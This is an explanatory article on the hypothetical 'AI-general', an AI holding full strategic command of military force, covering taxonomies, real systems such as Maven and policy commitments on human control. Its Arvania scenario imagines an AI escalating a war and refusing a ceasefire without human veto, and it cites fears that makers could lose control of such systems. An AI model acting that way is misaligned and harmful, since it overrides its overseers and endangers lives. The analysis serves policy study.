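# AI-general: handing all strategic decisions about military force to an AI system

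## Four uses of AI in war, and the one with no human in strategic command

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to fly aircraft, sort sensor data, propose targets and forecast what an enemy may do next. In most of these uses, a person still makes the important decision. In the most extreme arrangement, called "AI-general", an AI system makes a state's strategic decisions about military force and no human intervenes. The system decides whether to fight, for what purpose, with which forces, how far to escalate and when to stop. There is no public evidence that any state has done this, so the subject is hypothetical.

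The term belongs to a taxonomy in an article that Lushenko (2023) published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 29 November 2023. Lushenko, then a US Army lieutenant colonel teaching at the Army War College, wanted to know how far officers trust different uses of AI. He sorted the uses into four types of warfare, based on whether the machine works on tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or the machine has oversight.

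| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | Centaur warfare. Example: software finds an enemy arms cache and an officer decides whether to destroy it. | Minotaur warfare. Example: software directs a patrol of soldiers during a firefight. |
| **Strategic decisions** | Mosaic warfare. Example: software forecasts the enemy's next moves and compares strategies, and political leaders choose. | AI-general. Example (hypothetical): a government gives a system the order "win this war" and leaves the rest to it. |

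In Greek myth, a centaur has a human upper body and the lower body and legs of a horse. The defence analyst Paul Scharre used the term for teams in which people direct machines. A minotaur has a bull's head on a man's body, and Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, used it for the reverse arrangement, in which the AI commands and humans carry out its orders. Lushenko's minotaur cell also includes drones that pick and attack their own targets, even if they command no one.

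### What strategy covers

A tactical decision is about how to fight a particular engagement, such as which vehicle to hit first. Lushenko describes strategy as matching ends (objectives), ways (approaches to fighting) and means (finite stocks of people and equipment). For example, a government that wants a lost province back (the end) might blockade a port or invade (two possible ways) with the ships and brigades it has (the means).

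An AI-general would therefore have at least five kinds of decision to take:

- Starting a war: whether an event such as the killing of a border patrol warrants force at all, and when to use it.
- Setting the aim, which could be anything from restoring a frontier to removing the enemy's government.
- Allocating forces between fronts, and between fighting now and holding something back.
- Escalating, i.e. raising the intensity of the conflict or widening its scope, which strategists often picture as climbing a ladder.
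- Ending the war: whether to accept an offer, on what terms, or to fight on.

Strategic decisions differ from tactical ones in kind as well as in size. Lushenko cites the scholar Jon Lindsay's idea that combat might be modeled as a game, won by the side that destroys more of the enemy and keeps more of its own forces. A programmer can score that game, but strategy has no equivalent score, since a state can win most of its battles and still fail to get what it went to war for. Lushenko also quotes Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who expects "warbots" to make superb combatants but limited strategists.

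The line between the tactical and strategic levels is not always clear. The taxonomy leaves out the "operational" level that many militaries put between them for planning campaigns. A tactical act can also have strategic effects. For example, one strike on the wrong convoy may start a war that no government chose. But a decision counts as strategic by the question it settles, not by its effects, so a system with authority only over targets is not an AI-general, even if it causes a war.

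### One border crisis under four arrangements

Suppose two neighbouring countries, Arvania and Belmark, both claim a bridge. At three in the morning Arvanian sensors pick up forty Belmark armoured vehicles driving towards it, and an Arvanian guard post on the far bank stops answering its radio.

In centaur warfare, software at the Arvanian brigade headquarters merges the radar and drone pictures, marks the leading vehicles and recommends a strike. The brigade commander sees that the column has halted two kilometres short of the bridge and waits. The cabinet decides whether Arvania goes to war, and the software has no part in that decision.

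In minotaur warfare, an AI system directs the fighting instead of human commanders. For example, if a cabinet orders a brigade to hold a bridge, the system decides to send a platoon to a ridge, launches drones and selects their targets. The soldiers read their orders on a screen. Ministers still decide what the fighting is for and can call it off, although the system may fire on an enemy column while they are asleep.

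In mosaic warfare, the machine is in the capital. It compares the column with earlier Belmark exercises, estimates a 60 percent chance of an invasion, and lists three options (reinforce the river bank, strike the column, or offer talks) with the forces each would need. It ranks the strike first. The president has just spoken to her counterpart by phone and thinks he is bluffing for a domestic audience, so she offers talks.

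If the same system has the authority of an AI-general, the forecast and the three options are the same, but nobody is there to reject the ranking. The system treats the column as an invasion and strikes it. It then sets out to destroy Belmark's ability to try again, moving two brigades from the southern frontier and bombing airfields deep inside Belmark. At noon Belmark proposes a ceasefire. The system calculates that Arvania is ahead and refuses. The president may be able to follow all of this on a display.

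The last two versions of the crisis can run on the same software and data. They differ in whether a human refusal has any effect, and a state could change that with a new procedure and no new technology. Because the cells describe decisions, a single army can occupy several of them at once. Arvania could leave its strategy to the machine, including the decision to go to war, and still require a human officer to judge and approve each strike.

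### Degrees of delegation

"Machine oversight" covers more than one arrangement. Lushenko writes that in such systems the human is off the loop and exercises "limited, if any, oversight". Limited oversight could mean that a president approves nothing in advance but can still switch the system off. In the pure case of an AI-general, the president cannot switch it off, or at least nobody does.

The "loop" is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, Zweibelson (2023) describes the usual three positions for a human in relation to it. A human in the loop must approve anything significant before the machine does it. A human on the loop monitors a machine that acts by itself, or the machine pauses when it meets conditions that call for a person. Zweibelson's example is an air defence system that shoots at incoming rockets at once but may need a human decision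 when something as large as an aircraft appears. When the human is out of the loop, the machine runs the whole cycle alone.

Writers do not use these labels consistently. Lushenko's later article, *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), puts semi-autonomous drones under "on the loop", while Zweibelson lists drone operators among the people in the loop. A safer test is whether the action goes ahead if the human does nothing. A person still decides if the action stops, but otherwise the machine decides, and the human has a veto that is only as useful as the time and information available for using it.

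In strategy, a president in the loop signs each order to attack, to widen the war or to stop. A president on the loop might have ten minutes to cancel an order, or the system might have to wait for her approval before one defined step, such as using a nuclear weapon. If the president is out of the loop, the system's orders go out without her involvement. Only this last arrangement is the pure AI-general, although the second could come close in a fast crisis.

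Delegation also varies in how many decisions it covers. A state might automate one strategic decision, such as whether to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and leave the others to humans. An AI-general makes all of them, including whether to end the war, so it can revise its earlier choices, which a single automatic response cannot do.

Even in the pure case, people build the system, choose its data and write its mandate, which sets its aims, limits and expiry date before it begins to act. But no human exercises judgement while the system is making decisions, which is when most of the relevant facts arrive.

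### Names that mislead

The "general" in AI-general is a military rank, unrelated to artificial general intelligence, the still hypothetical kind of AI that, in Zweibelson's definition, would equal or exceed human performance at any task in any domain. Artificial general intelligence is a level of ability, whereas an AI-general is defined by the authority it is given, so either can exist without the other. A government could keep a highly capable system as an adviser or put a mediocre one in command. Lushenko's taxonomy does not distinguish between capable and mediocre systems in command.

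Lushenko's other name for the cell, "singleton", is more problematic. The philosopher Bostrom (2005) brought the word into this field in *What is a Singleton?*, borrowing it from set theory, where it means a set with one member. He used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. That agency could be a world government rather than a machine. The military use of the word owes much to Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, which imagines a superintelligent AI (one far beyond human ability in nearly every field) as the central decision-maker for an organisation, a nation or all of civilisation, with humanity "under the loop".

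An AI-general differs from Bostrom's singleton in that it has an enemy. Two hostile states could each put an AI-general in command, and a world with two such rivals is by definition not a singleton.

"Mosaic warfare" also had a settled meaning before Lushenko used it for one of his categories. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, presented the idea in August 2017. In DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"* (2017), the tiles of the mosaic are cheap sensors, command posts, and crewed and uncrewed vehicles that commanders can combine quickly. DARPA has since stressed that many of the platforms should be expendable, so that a force can fight in the open and accept losing some. Lushenko uses the term for a way of making decisions rather than a design for a force. In his version, algorithms help leaders choose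 a strategy under human supervision, and he treats this as equivalent to what the retired Marine general John Allen calls "hyperwar".

Journalists use an even looser term. The Nation has written of "robot generals" that tell soldiers where, when and how to kill, and that might in some scenarios control nuclear weapons. Most of that description fits minotaur warfare, and only the control of nuclear weapons comes close to strategic command.

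### Who calls it the most dangerous

Lushenko says little about the AI-general. He writes that it gives the technology "extraordinary latitude" to shape the course of a country's warfighting. It could let countries gain and keep advantages over their adversaries in time and space, which would shape the outcome of a war. He adds that it "may have serious implications for the offense-defense balance", the relative ease of attacking and defending. That balance matters because a state that expects to gain by attacking has more reason to strike first, which gives its neighbours more reason to fear that it will. Lushenko does not say whether an AI-general would favour attack or defence.

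The officers in his survey trusted the AI-general least of the four types, but he does not claim that it is the most dangerous. The nearest thing to a ranking comes from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. Its essay *Strategic Centaurs* starts from chess between human-machine teams, where the human adds nothing once a player has only thirty to sixty seconds for a move. The essay argues that speed will push armies towards machine control in the same way, and that this may be appropriate at the tactical and operational levels, but that a "strategic minotaur", in effect an AI general officer, raises moral and ethical problems. The institute's *Neocentaur* takes a firmer position, arguing that commanders must avoid a drift into machine control at the strategic level and should permit it at lower levels only by deliberate decision. The philosopher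 Robert Sparrow takes a similar view in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with Lushenko and Henschke, where he suggests that "Win this war" is not the right level of decision to give to an AI.

These arguments against the AI-general do not compare the expected harm from all four uses. Such a comparison could rank another use as worse. Minotaur systems are closer to existing practice than an AI-general, and many small errors, or one that starts a war, may cause more expected harm than a catastrophe that no state ever makes possible. The case for putting the AI-general first rests on how bad the worst outcome could be and how hard it would be to stop.

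Several separate arguments support that case. A strategic mistake does more harm, because an error about war aims misdirects every engagement that follows from it. Speed could also remove the chance to correct the mistake. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre warns of "flash wars" that would spiral as quickly and inexplicably as a stock market flash crash, with no way for humans to call a timeout. Zweibelson points out that humans on both sides have so far devised and run nuclear deterrence, with a shared human outlook on survival, and he doubts that the balance would hold if one side gave its part to a machine. (He has a superintelligence in mind, but the doubt applies to weaker systems as well.) He also expects a race to build such systems first and expects their makers to lose control of them, though the fear about losing control does depend on superintelligence. The last argument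 is about responsibility. Sparrow says that a computer will not stand trial for war crimes and cannot explain to a grieving relative why a son has come home in a body bag.

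## What militaries have built and what states have ruled out

The nearest thing to an AI-general in the public record is a Chinese program that commands simulated forces. Real forces use AI for narrower work, such as finding targets and drafting plans for a person to approve. Most government promises about human control concern either nuclear weapons or individual weapons that pick their own targets. Neither kind would cover a conventional war run by a machine.

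### A commander confined to a laboratory

Researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University, in Shijiazhuang, have built what they call a "virtual commander". A team under the senior engineer Jia Chenxing described it in a Chinese-language journal in May 2024. Chen then reported on it in the South China Morning Post article *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*.

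The program takes in the state of a simulated war and issues orders. It holds supreme command in large wargames that involve every branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander*, it can stand in for human commanders, and nobody interferes with its decisions during the games.

Jia's team wanted the AI commander for testing war plans. The team wrote that China's existing simulations of joint operations gave poor results. The plans concern places such as Taiwan and the South China Sea. A simulated war needs someone in command, and a program can play the part as often as the researchers like, which few senior officers have time to do. The team modelled the program on human commanders, including their experience, personality, ways of thinking and flaws. This makes sense for finding out how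 a plan would fare under the kind of person who would carry it out. It would be an odd way to build the best possible strategist, so good results in these games would not show that a machine commands better than a general.

The program also falls short of an AI-general even within a wargame. It does not have to interpret real intelligence, which can contain gaps and deliberate deceptions. And the people who set up a wargame normally decide beforehand who is fighting whom and over what, so the program starts after they have made the first strategic decisions.

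It is confined because only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA, under the principle that "the Party commands the gun". Chen reports that drones and robotic dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire, while humans remain in command at headquarters. War on the Rocks has noted that the PLA's official newspaper also wants final authority to stay with humans. In Lushenko's terms, China is moving towards minotaur warfare at the tactical level but has kept AI out of real strategic command.

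Even so, *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) finds that the PLA sees AI in command decision-making as a chance to challenge the military dominance of the United States and NATO. Defense One (2025) describes two Chinese systems. "War Skull", a wargaming program whose second generation dates from 2020, switches between modular strategies to suit different adversaries, though it is uncertain how well it would work in real combat. "Aiwu LLM+", from a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University, combines a large language model (an AI system trained on text) with data analysis and a virtual assistant to help staff plan tasks inside a command network. Neither system is known to have authority over real forces.

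### Maven and the American planning systems

The Pentagon's main AI system for running operations is the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform from Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to have software label objects in drone video. Maven now takes in satellite images, drone video, radar, infrared readings, intercepted signals and location data from more than 150 sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). On the screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes a weapons platform and a munition for each target.

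Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. This is the company's account of its own product, and it doesn't specify how long anyone reviews a recommendation before approving it. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. According to Tom's Hardware, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war.

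American forces used Maven heavily against Iran in 2026, in what the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that it had helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, as Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported. That is about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. At the same conference another official, James Mazol, said that the number of users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. (Tom's Hardware gave more than 20,000 "active" users in March, so the two figures probably count different things.)

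Maven is now hard to avoid in the US military. In a letter of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a "program of record", which gives it a stable place in the budget, by the end of September. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October. Feinberg's letter calls for "AI-enabled decision-making" to be the cornerstone of American strategy, but Maven makes recommendations and is not an AI-general.

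Most of this is centaur warfare, in which a human makes the decisions and those decisions are tactical. But the work is spreading to higher-level decisions. Stanley told the same conference that his job is "no longer just the tactical use cases", and that he wants to connect supply and procurement data so that the department can prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days. Strategy depends partly on means, including how long a country can keep fighting, so software that estimates this is already informing strategy.

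Whitworth announced that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending combatant commanders intelligence reports that were "100 percent machine-generated", with "no human hands" in writing or distributing them. A SoylentNews repost of the Tom's Hardware article also quotes his wish to use the system "for everything, not just targeting". Commanders would still decide what to do about the reports, but nobody would have checked them before they arrived.

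A second American programme, Thunderforge, was designed for work closer to strategy. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced the prototype in March 2025, with Scale AI as the main contractor. Its first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Planners give it intelligence and information about the forces on each side, and it helps them draft plans for a whole theatre and simulates how those plans might turn out. Staff officers then revise the results, and commanders choose. Thunderforge fits Lushenko's mosaic cell because it works on strategic and campaign questions under human oversight.

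These systems mainly help with allocating forces, one of the five kinds of decision that an AI-general would make. Maven found targets for a war that the American government had already chosen to fight. There is no public evidence that the US government has given either system authority to start a war, set its aims, widen it or accept a ceasefire.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have promised human control most readily for nuclear weapons. The United States promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using them. Britain's defence ministry promised the same year to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons, whatever AI it put into its strategic systems. France, Britain and the United States had also jointly committed that summer,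 in a paper for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

China joined the United States in a narrower statement on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording doesn't cover the steps before the decision. Suppose software wrongly reports a hundred incoming missiles, and a president with eight minutes to respond orders a launch. The launch would be consistent with the statement because a human made the decision. Under the French, British and American wording, a human would also have to be involved in detecting the attack, because detection is critical to informing the decision.

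These are all political statements rather than treaties. Nobody inspects the systems they cover, and a later government could drop the promise by publishing a new policy.

Congress has put part of the American position into law. The defence authorisation act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, states that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. But this section is a statement of policy and contains no penalty. The act for 2026 describes targeting and launch authorisation as "inherently governmental" functions, according to SoylentNews. In American law that phrase usually means work that the government may not hand to contractors. It is less clear whether the phrase would stop the government from giving the work to software that it runs itself.

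The UN General Assembly has made the broadest demand. In resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, it "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications as a whole, including any systems that contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. That would rule out fully automatic retaliation as well as a machine that chose to strike first. (The Soviet Perimeter system is the usual example of a move towards automatic retaliation.)

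Resolutions of this kind do not bind states, even when the Assembly uses the word "demands", and the states that matter most did not support this one. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The votes against included Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) points out that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan abstained.

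France and Britain voted against the resolution even though it quotes their own policy with approval. RSIS attributes the nuclear states' votes to their concern about any regulation of how they use nuclear weapons. A government can interpret its own promise, but a demand from the Assembly invites others to ask for proof. The votes do not show that any of these states plans to automate a launch. India, which abstained, told a UN disarmament debate on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

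### Rules for weapons and for military AI in general

The best-known American rule on autonomy in conventional war is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It binds the department, which can also rewrite it. The January 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review certain kinds before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

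The phrase "use of force" could cover a decision to go to war, but the directive applies it only to weapon systems. A program that tells a human-crewed fleet to blockade a port is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover it. Even for weapons, the rule depends on testing, which the Pentagon now has less capacity to do. According to a March 2026 Brennan Center for Justice report cited by SoylentNews, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing.

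In the same month, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a stricter bill, the AI Guardrails Act, which would forbid the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. As SoylentNews describes it, this bill too is about the act of killing, so a machine could still decide to go to war if humans authorised every shot.

International talks have a similar focus. They concern weapons that can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention, and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on such weapons. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend what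 legal force it should have, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a binding text was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

The convention works by consensus, so one opponent can block a text. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The strongest proposal, from the Red Cross, would ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and would restrict the rest. It would not cover strategic command, so a state could accept it and still let a machine decide when to go to war.

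A separate set of UN resolutions deals with military AI as a whole. The General Assembly adopted the first, 79/239, on 24 December 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The preamble of the General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* refers to safeguards that include "measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force". Of all the texts in this field, this passage comes closest to covering a decision to go to war, because it is not limited to nuclear arms or to one type of weapon. But it is in the preamble of a non-binding resolution, and it does not specify which decisions a human must make.

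A follow-up, resolution 80/58 of 5 December 2025, led to three days of informal discussion in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes the discussion as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The resolution had passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against it, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

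The two largest military powers have begun to talk directly about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) describes the channel as a proposed alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security. The channel could help one government tell the other that a military system had done something nobody ordered, but it would not limit which decisions either government may hand to a machine.

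The same report quotes Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, who warned in October that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", including in the nuclear domain. He said AI is entering early warning, reconnaissance and many other tasks, and it is hard to tell when people lose control. His institute has opened a forum on military AI and is drafting voluntary guidelines for industry.

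### Where a conventional war falls

| Commitment | Date | Legal force | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and US joint paper | 2022 | Political statement | Informing and executing nuclear decisions |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | Binds the department, which can change it | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| US-China understanding | 16 November 2024 | Political statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
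| US defence act for 2025 | December 2024 | Statute, as a statement of policy | Carrying out a president's nuclear decisions |
| UN resolution 79/239 | 24 December 2024 | Not binding | Military AI in general |
| UN resolution 80/23 | 1 December 2025 | Not binding | Nuclear command, control and communications |
| US-China AI dialogue | September 2026 | Agreement to talk | AI incidents |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons | November 2026 | Two years to draft, legal force undecided | Weapons that select and attack targets |

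Suppose Arvania, the country with the disputed bridge, has no nuclear weapons and has accepted every rule in the table that could apply to it. It then gives an AI system authority to start, widen and end wars. The system orders an attack on Belmark, moves brigades and refuses a ceasefire. Human officers approve each strike and human crews carry it out. Arvania has broken none of the rules it accepted by delegating these decisions. The attack may well be illegal under the UN Charter, but it would be just as illegal if a president had ordered it.

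If Arvania did have nuclear weapons, it would have to leave any decision to launch them to the president, but the system could still run the conventional war. This would satisfy the understanding between the United States and China, although by the time the president was asked, the system might have destroyed Belmark's air force and brought Belmark close to using nuclear weapons of its own. The French, British and American wording gives a stronger basis for objecting. One could argue that running the conventional war is an action "critical to informing" the nuclear decision, because it creates much of the situation in which the president must choose. None of the three governments is known to have read its promise that way, and the more natural reading covers only warning and intelligence.

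National law on who may command is a more likely obstacle. China's rule that only the Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA does cover conventional war, and it is why the virtual commander is confined to a laboratory. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. Both rules were written to settle which people hold power over the army, and neither mentions machines. A court or a party congress might conclude that this power cannot pass to software. But neither rule would stop the commission or the president from keeping formal authority and approving whatever the system proposed.

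## How advice could turn into command

A president who approves whatever a machine proposes still has the legal power to refuse, but until she uses it, the war will go much as it would under an AI-general. A government could reach that point without deciding to hand over command. Its staff might let software draw up the target lists, come to rely on software that plans better than they do, or carry out plans they don't understand. A ruler might also turn to machines because he distrusts his generals. How far this would go depends partly on whether officers would resist, which researchers have begun to test in experiments.

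### Strategy inside a target list

In 2014 Heather Roff described what she called the "Strategic Robot Problem". Most of the debate about killer robots was about whether a machine could spare civilians, but Roff looked at an earlier stage, when a military decides what to attack. She argued that drawing up target lists is inherently strategic, and that giving this job to a machine undermines the existing command structure.

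Suppose Arvania wants Belmark's army to leave a disputed bridge. Its planners first ask what would make the army leave. They might decide to attack its fuel supply, since tanks cannot stay where they cannot refuel, and then list the depots, pipelines and rail junctions, rank them and match each to a weapon. Other planners with the same aim might try to frighten Belmark's government and list its power stations. Each list rests on a theory of why Belmark would give in. If software writes the list, it also chooses how to fight and commits much of the weaponry to that approach. An officer could check every entry on a list of four hundred for accuracy and legality without asking whether fuel was the right target.

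An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) separates two effects of decision-support systems (software that recommends while a person formally decides). They shape how people respond to a recommended target, and they allow a military to find and attack more lawful targets, more quickly. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, human judgement risks becoming "increasingly procedural". Slower staffs sometimes ran out of targets, which gave ministers an occasion to ask what the bombing was for. Software that keeps supplying new targets may remove that occasion.

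Roff's argument doesn't apply to every strategic decision. A target list determines how to fight and where to use munitions, but ministers still decide whether to fight and when to stop. The argument is also weaker for single targets, because adding one truck to a list made by people doesn't amount to choosing a strategy. Sparrow and Henschke, who cite Roff among those who doubt that machines can make such judgements, reply that the context often makes the choice easy, since every enemy tank or submarine in a given area may be a legitimate target. This reply addresses the worry about recognising lawful targets better than it addresses Roff's argument, because destroying every tank in an area may be lawful but do nothing to achieve the purpose of the war.

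### Machine heads and human hands

Sparrow and Henschke have their own account of how machines could come to command people. Where machines replace people, they will often replace those who plan and direct before those who do physical work. The founders of AI research expected abstract reasoning to be the hard part, but seeing, moving and handling objects turned out to be harder, and in 2023 robotics was still progressing much more slowly than AI.

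In Amazon's warehouses, an algorithm already stores goods wherever they will be quickest to collect, so workers could not find an item without the handheld device that tells them where to go. Long-haul truck drivers increasingly follow routes that software assigns, while sensors report their speed. In war, software such as Maven can already find targets, but people are needed to clear buildings, load guns and service ships' engines.

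An AI's advice can become command without a formal decision. The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke give the example of a US Army infantry headset, for which the army has sought an "AI-enabled digital battlefield assistant". Such an assistant could draw on many more sensors than the soldier wearing the headset. Once it is usually right, a soldier who overrules it puts the squad at risk, and perhaps wrongs them. Its advice would gradually acquire the "psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". Sparrow and Henschke extend the idea to a force of humans and robots commanded by the AI equivalent of a general officer. AI learns a wargame by playing it many times, and they think the main obstacle is that existing simulations do not represent weapons, units and terrain accurately enough for the lessons to carry over to a real war.

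This comparison shows that machines may learn to plan before they learn to dig trenches, but not that they will plan better than people. An army has thousands of infantry soldiers and few generals, so replacing a general saves almost no labour, and a state would do it only to get better or faster decisions. Sparrow and Henschke expect the faster side to win. That is plausible for air defence, but less so for war aims, which governments can often take days to settle. Even a perfect model of the terrain would not predict whether Belmark's government would survive the loss of a province. Sparrow and Henschke's AI general would also lack full strategic command, because they presume that civilian leaders would set its war objectives.

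Sparrow and Henschke also consider why an army might refuse to let a machine command its soldiers. In Kant's ethics, people must never be treated merely as means to an end, and it is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers that respect. A second objection, from the republican tradition in political philosophy, is that a machine's power over people is arbitrary because it cannot take part in giving and answering reasons. Sparrow and Henschke see merit in both objections but point out that human officers also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. They add that if it is wrong for a machine to give a soldier orders, armies that use autonomous weapons will find it difficult to explain why a machine may kill one.

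### Plans that commanders cannot follow

In 1863 General Ulysses S. Grant cut his army off from its supply lines and marched it deep into Confederate territory to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried out his part, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect future commanders to be in Sherman's position, but with an AI system making the plan.

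Hill and Blair claim that advanced AI will devise better strategies than people in some complex domains, because it can detect patterns too faint for humans and practise against itself without human examples. They argue that the more original a plan is, the harder it will be to understand. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts at first thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake, but the move proved pivotal. Hill and Blair do not expect explanations to solve the problem, because a system can give a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and a commander at war has no time to check whether the account is accurate. She must therefore either act on a plan she cannot assess or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who follows his own AI's plans.

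The strength of this dilemma depends on how often baffling plans are good. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 sound and 100 bad, and experienced officers object to 5 percent of the sound plans and 80 percent of the bad ones. They will object to 45 sound plans and 80 bad ones, so 64 percent of their objections will be right, and the commander should listen to them even though the system is right nine times out of ten. If the system is instead so inventive that the officers object to half of the sound plans, they will object to 450 sound plans and the same 80 bad ones, and only 15 percent of their objections will be right.

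Hill and Blair assume something like the second case. A commander could tell the two cases apart only from a record of how the machine's strangest plans had turned out. Go provides such a record because its rules are fixed and each game has a clear result. In a sense, Sherman also had one for Grant, whom he knew and trusted. A strategic command system's record would come from simulations and perhaps a few small conflicts, and its first major war would differ from all of them.

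An enemy that obeys its AI is also a less certain threat than it looks, because bad advice would make it easier to beat. But a government cannot know in advance how good the enemy's AI is, and fear of losing may be enough to make it obey its own. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed their decisions by questioning the logic of AI recommendations. They present the delay as a drawback, though human oversight consists mostly of such questioning. As a remedy, they propose having independently built AI systems check one another.

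### A ruler who distrusts his generals

China's military newspaper has promised for years that machines will not replace commanders, but Xi Jinping has been removing the country's senior officers. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Five of the six members Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are now gone. That leaves Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

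In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Jaehwan Lim, a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, sees the purges as a sign of distrust in human commanders and the PLA's investment in AI as a sign of hope that machines can make up for them. He builds on a Foreign Affairs article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese procurement requests and suggested that China's leaders may look to decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

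To find out what the military itself publishes about this, Lim collected more than 145,000 articles from the PLA Daily, the commission's official newspaper, dated January 2018 to June 2026. He picked out about 57,000 on AI, command or party control and searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming human authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander, in words such as "the commander decides". The number of these articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

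The increase is less dramatic when compared with the growth in the newspaper's coverage of AI. Articles that mention AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share affirming human authority went from about 4.7 to 6.1 percent. Articles that link AI to command also roughly tripled. The newspaper has kept repeating its promise as this coverage grew, but the counts are weak evidence that it has become more insistent.

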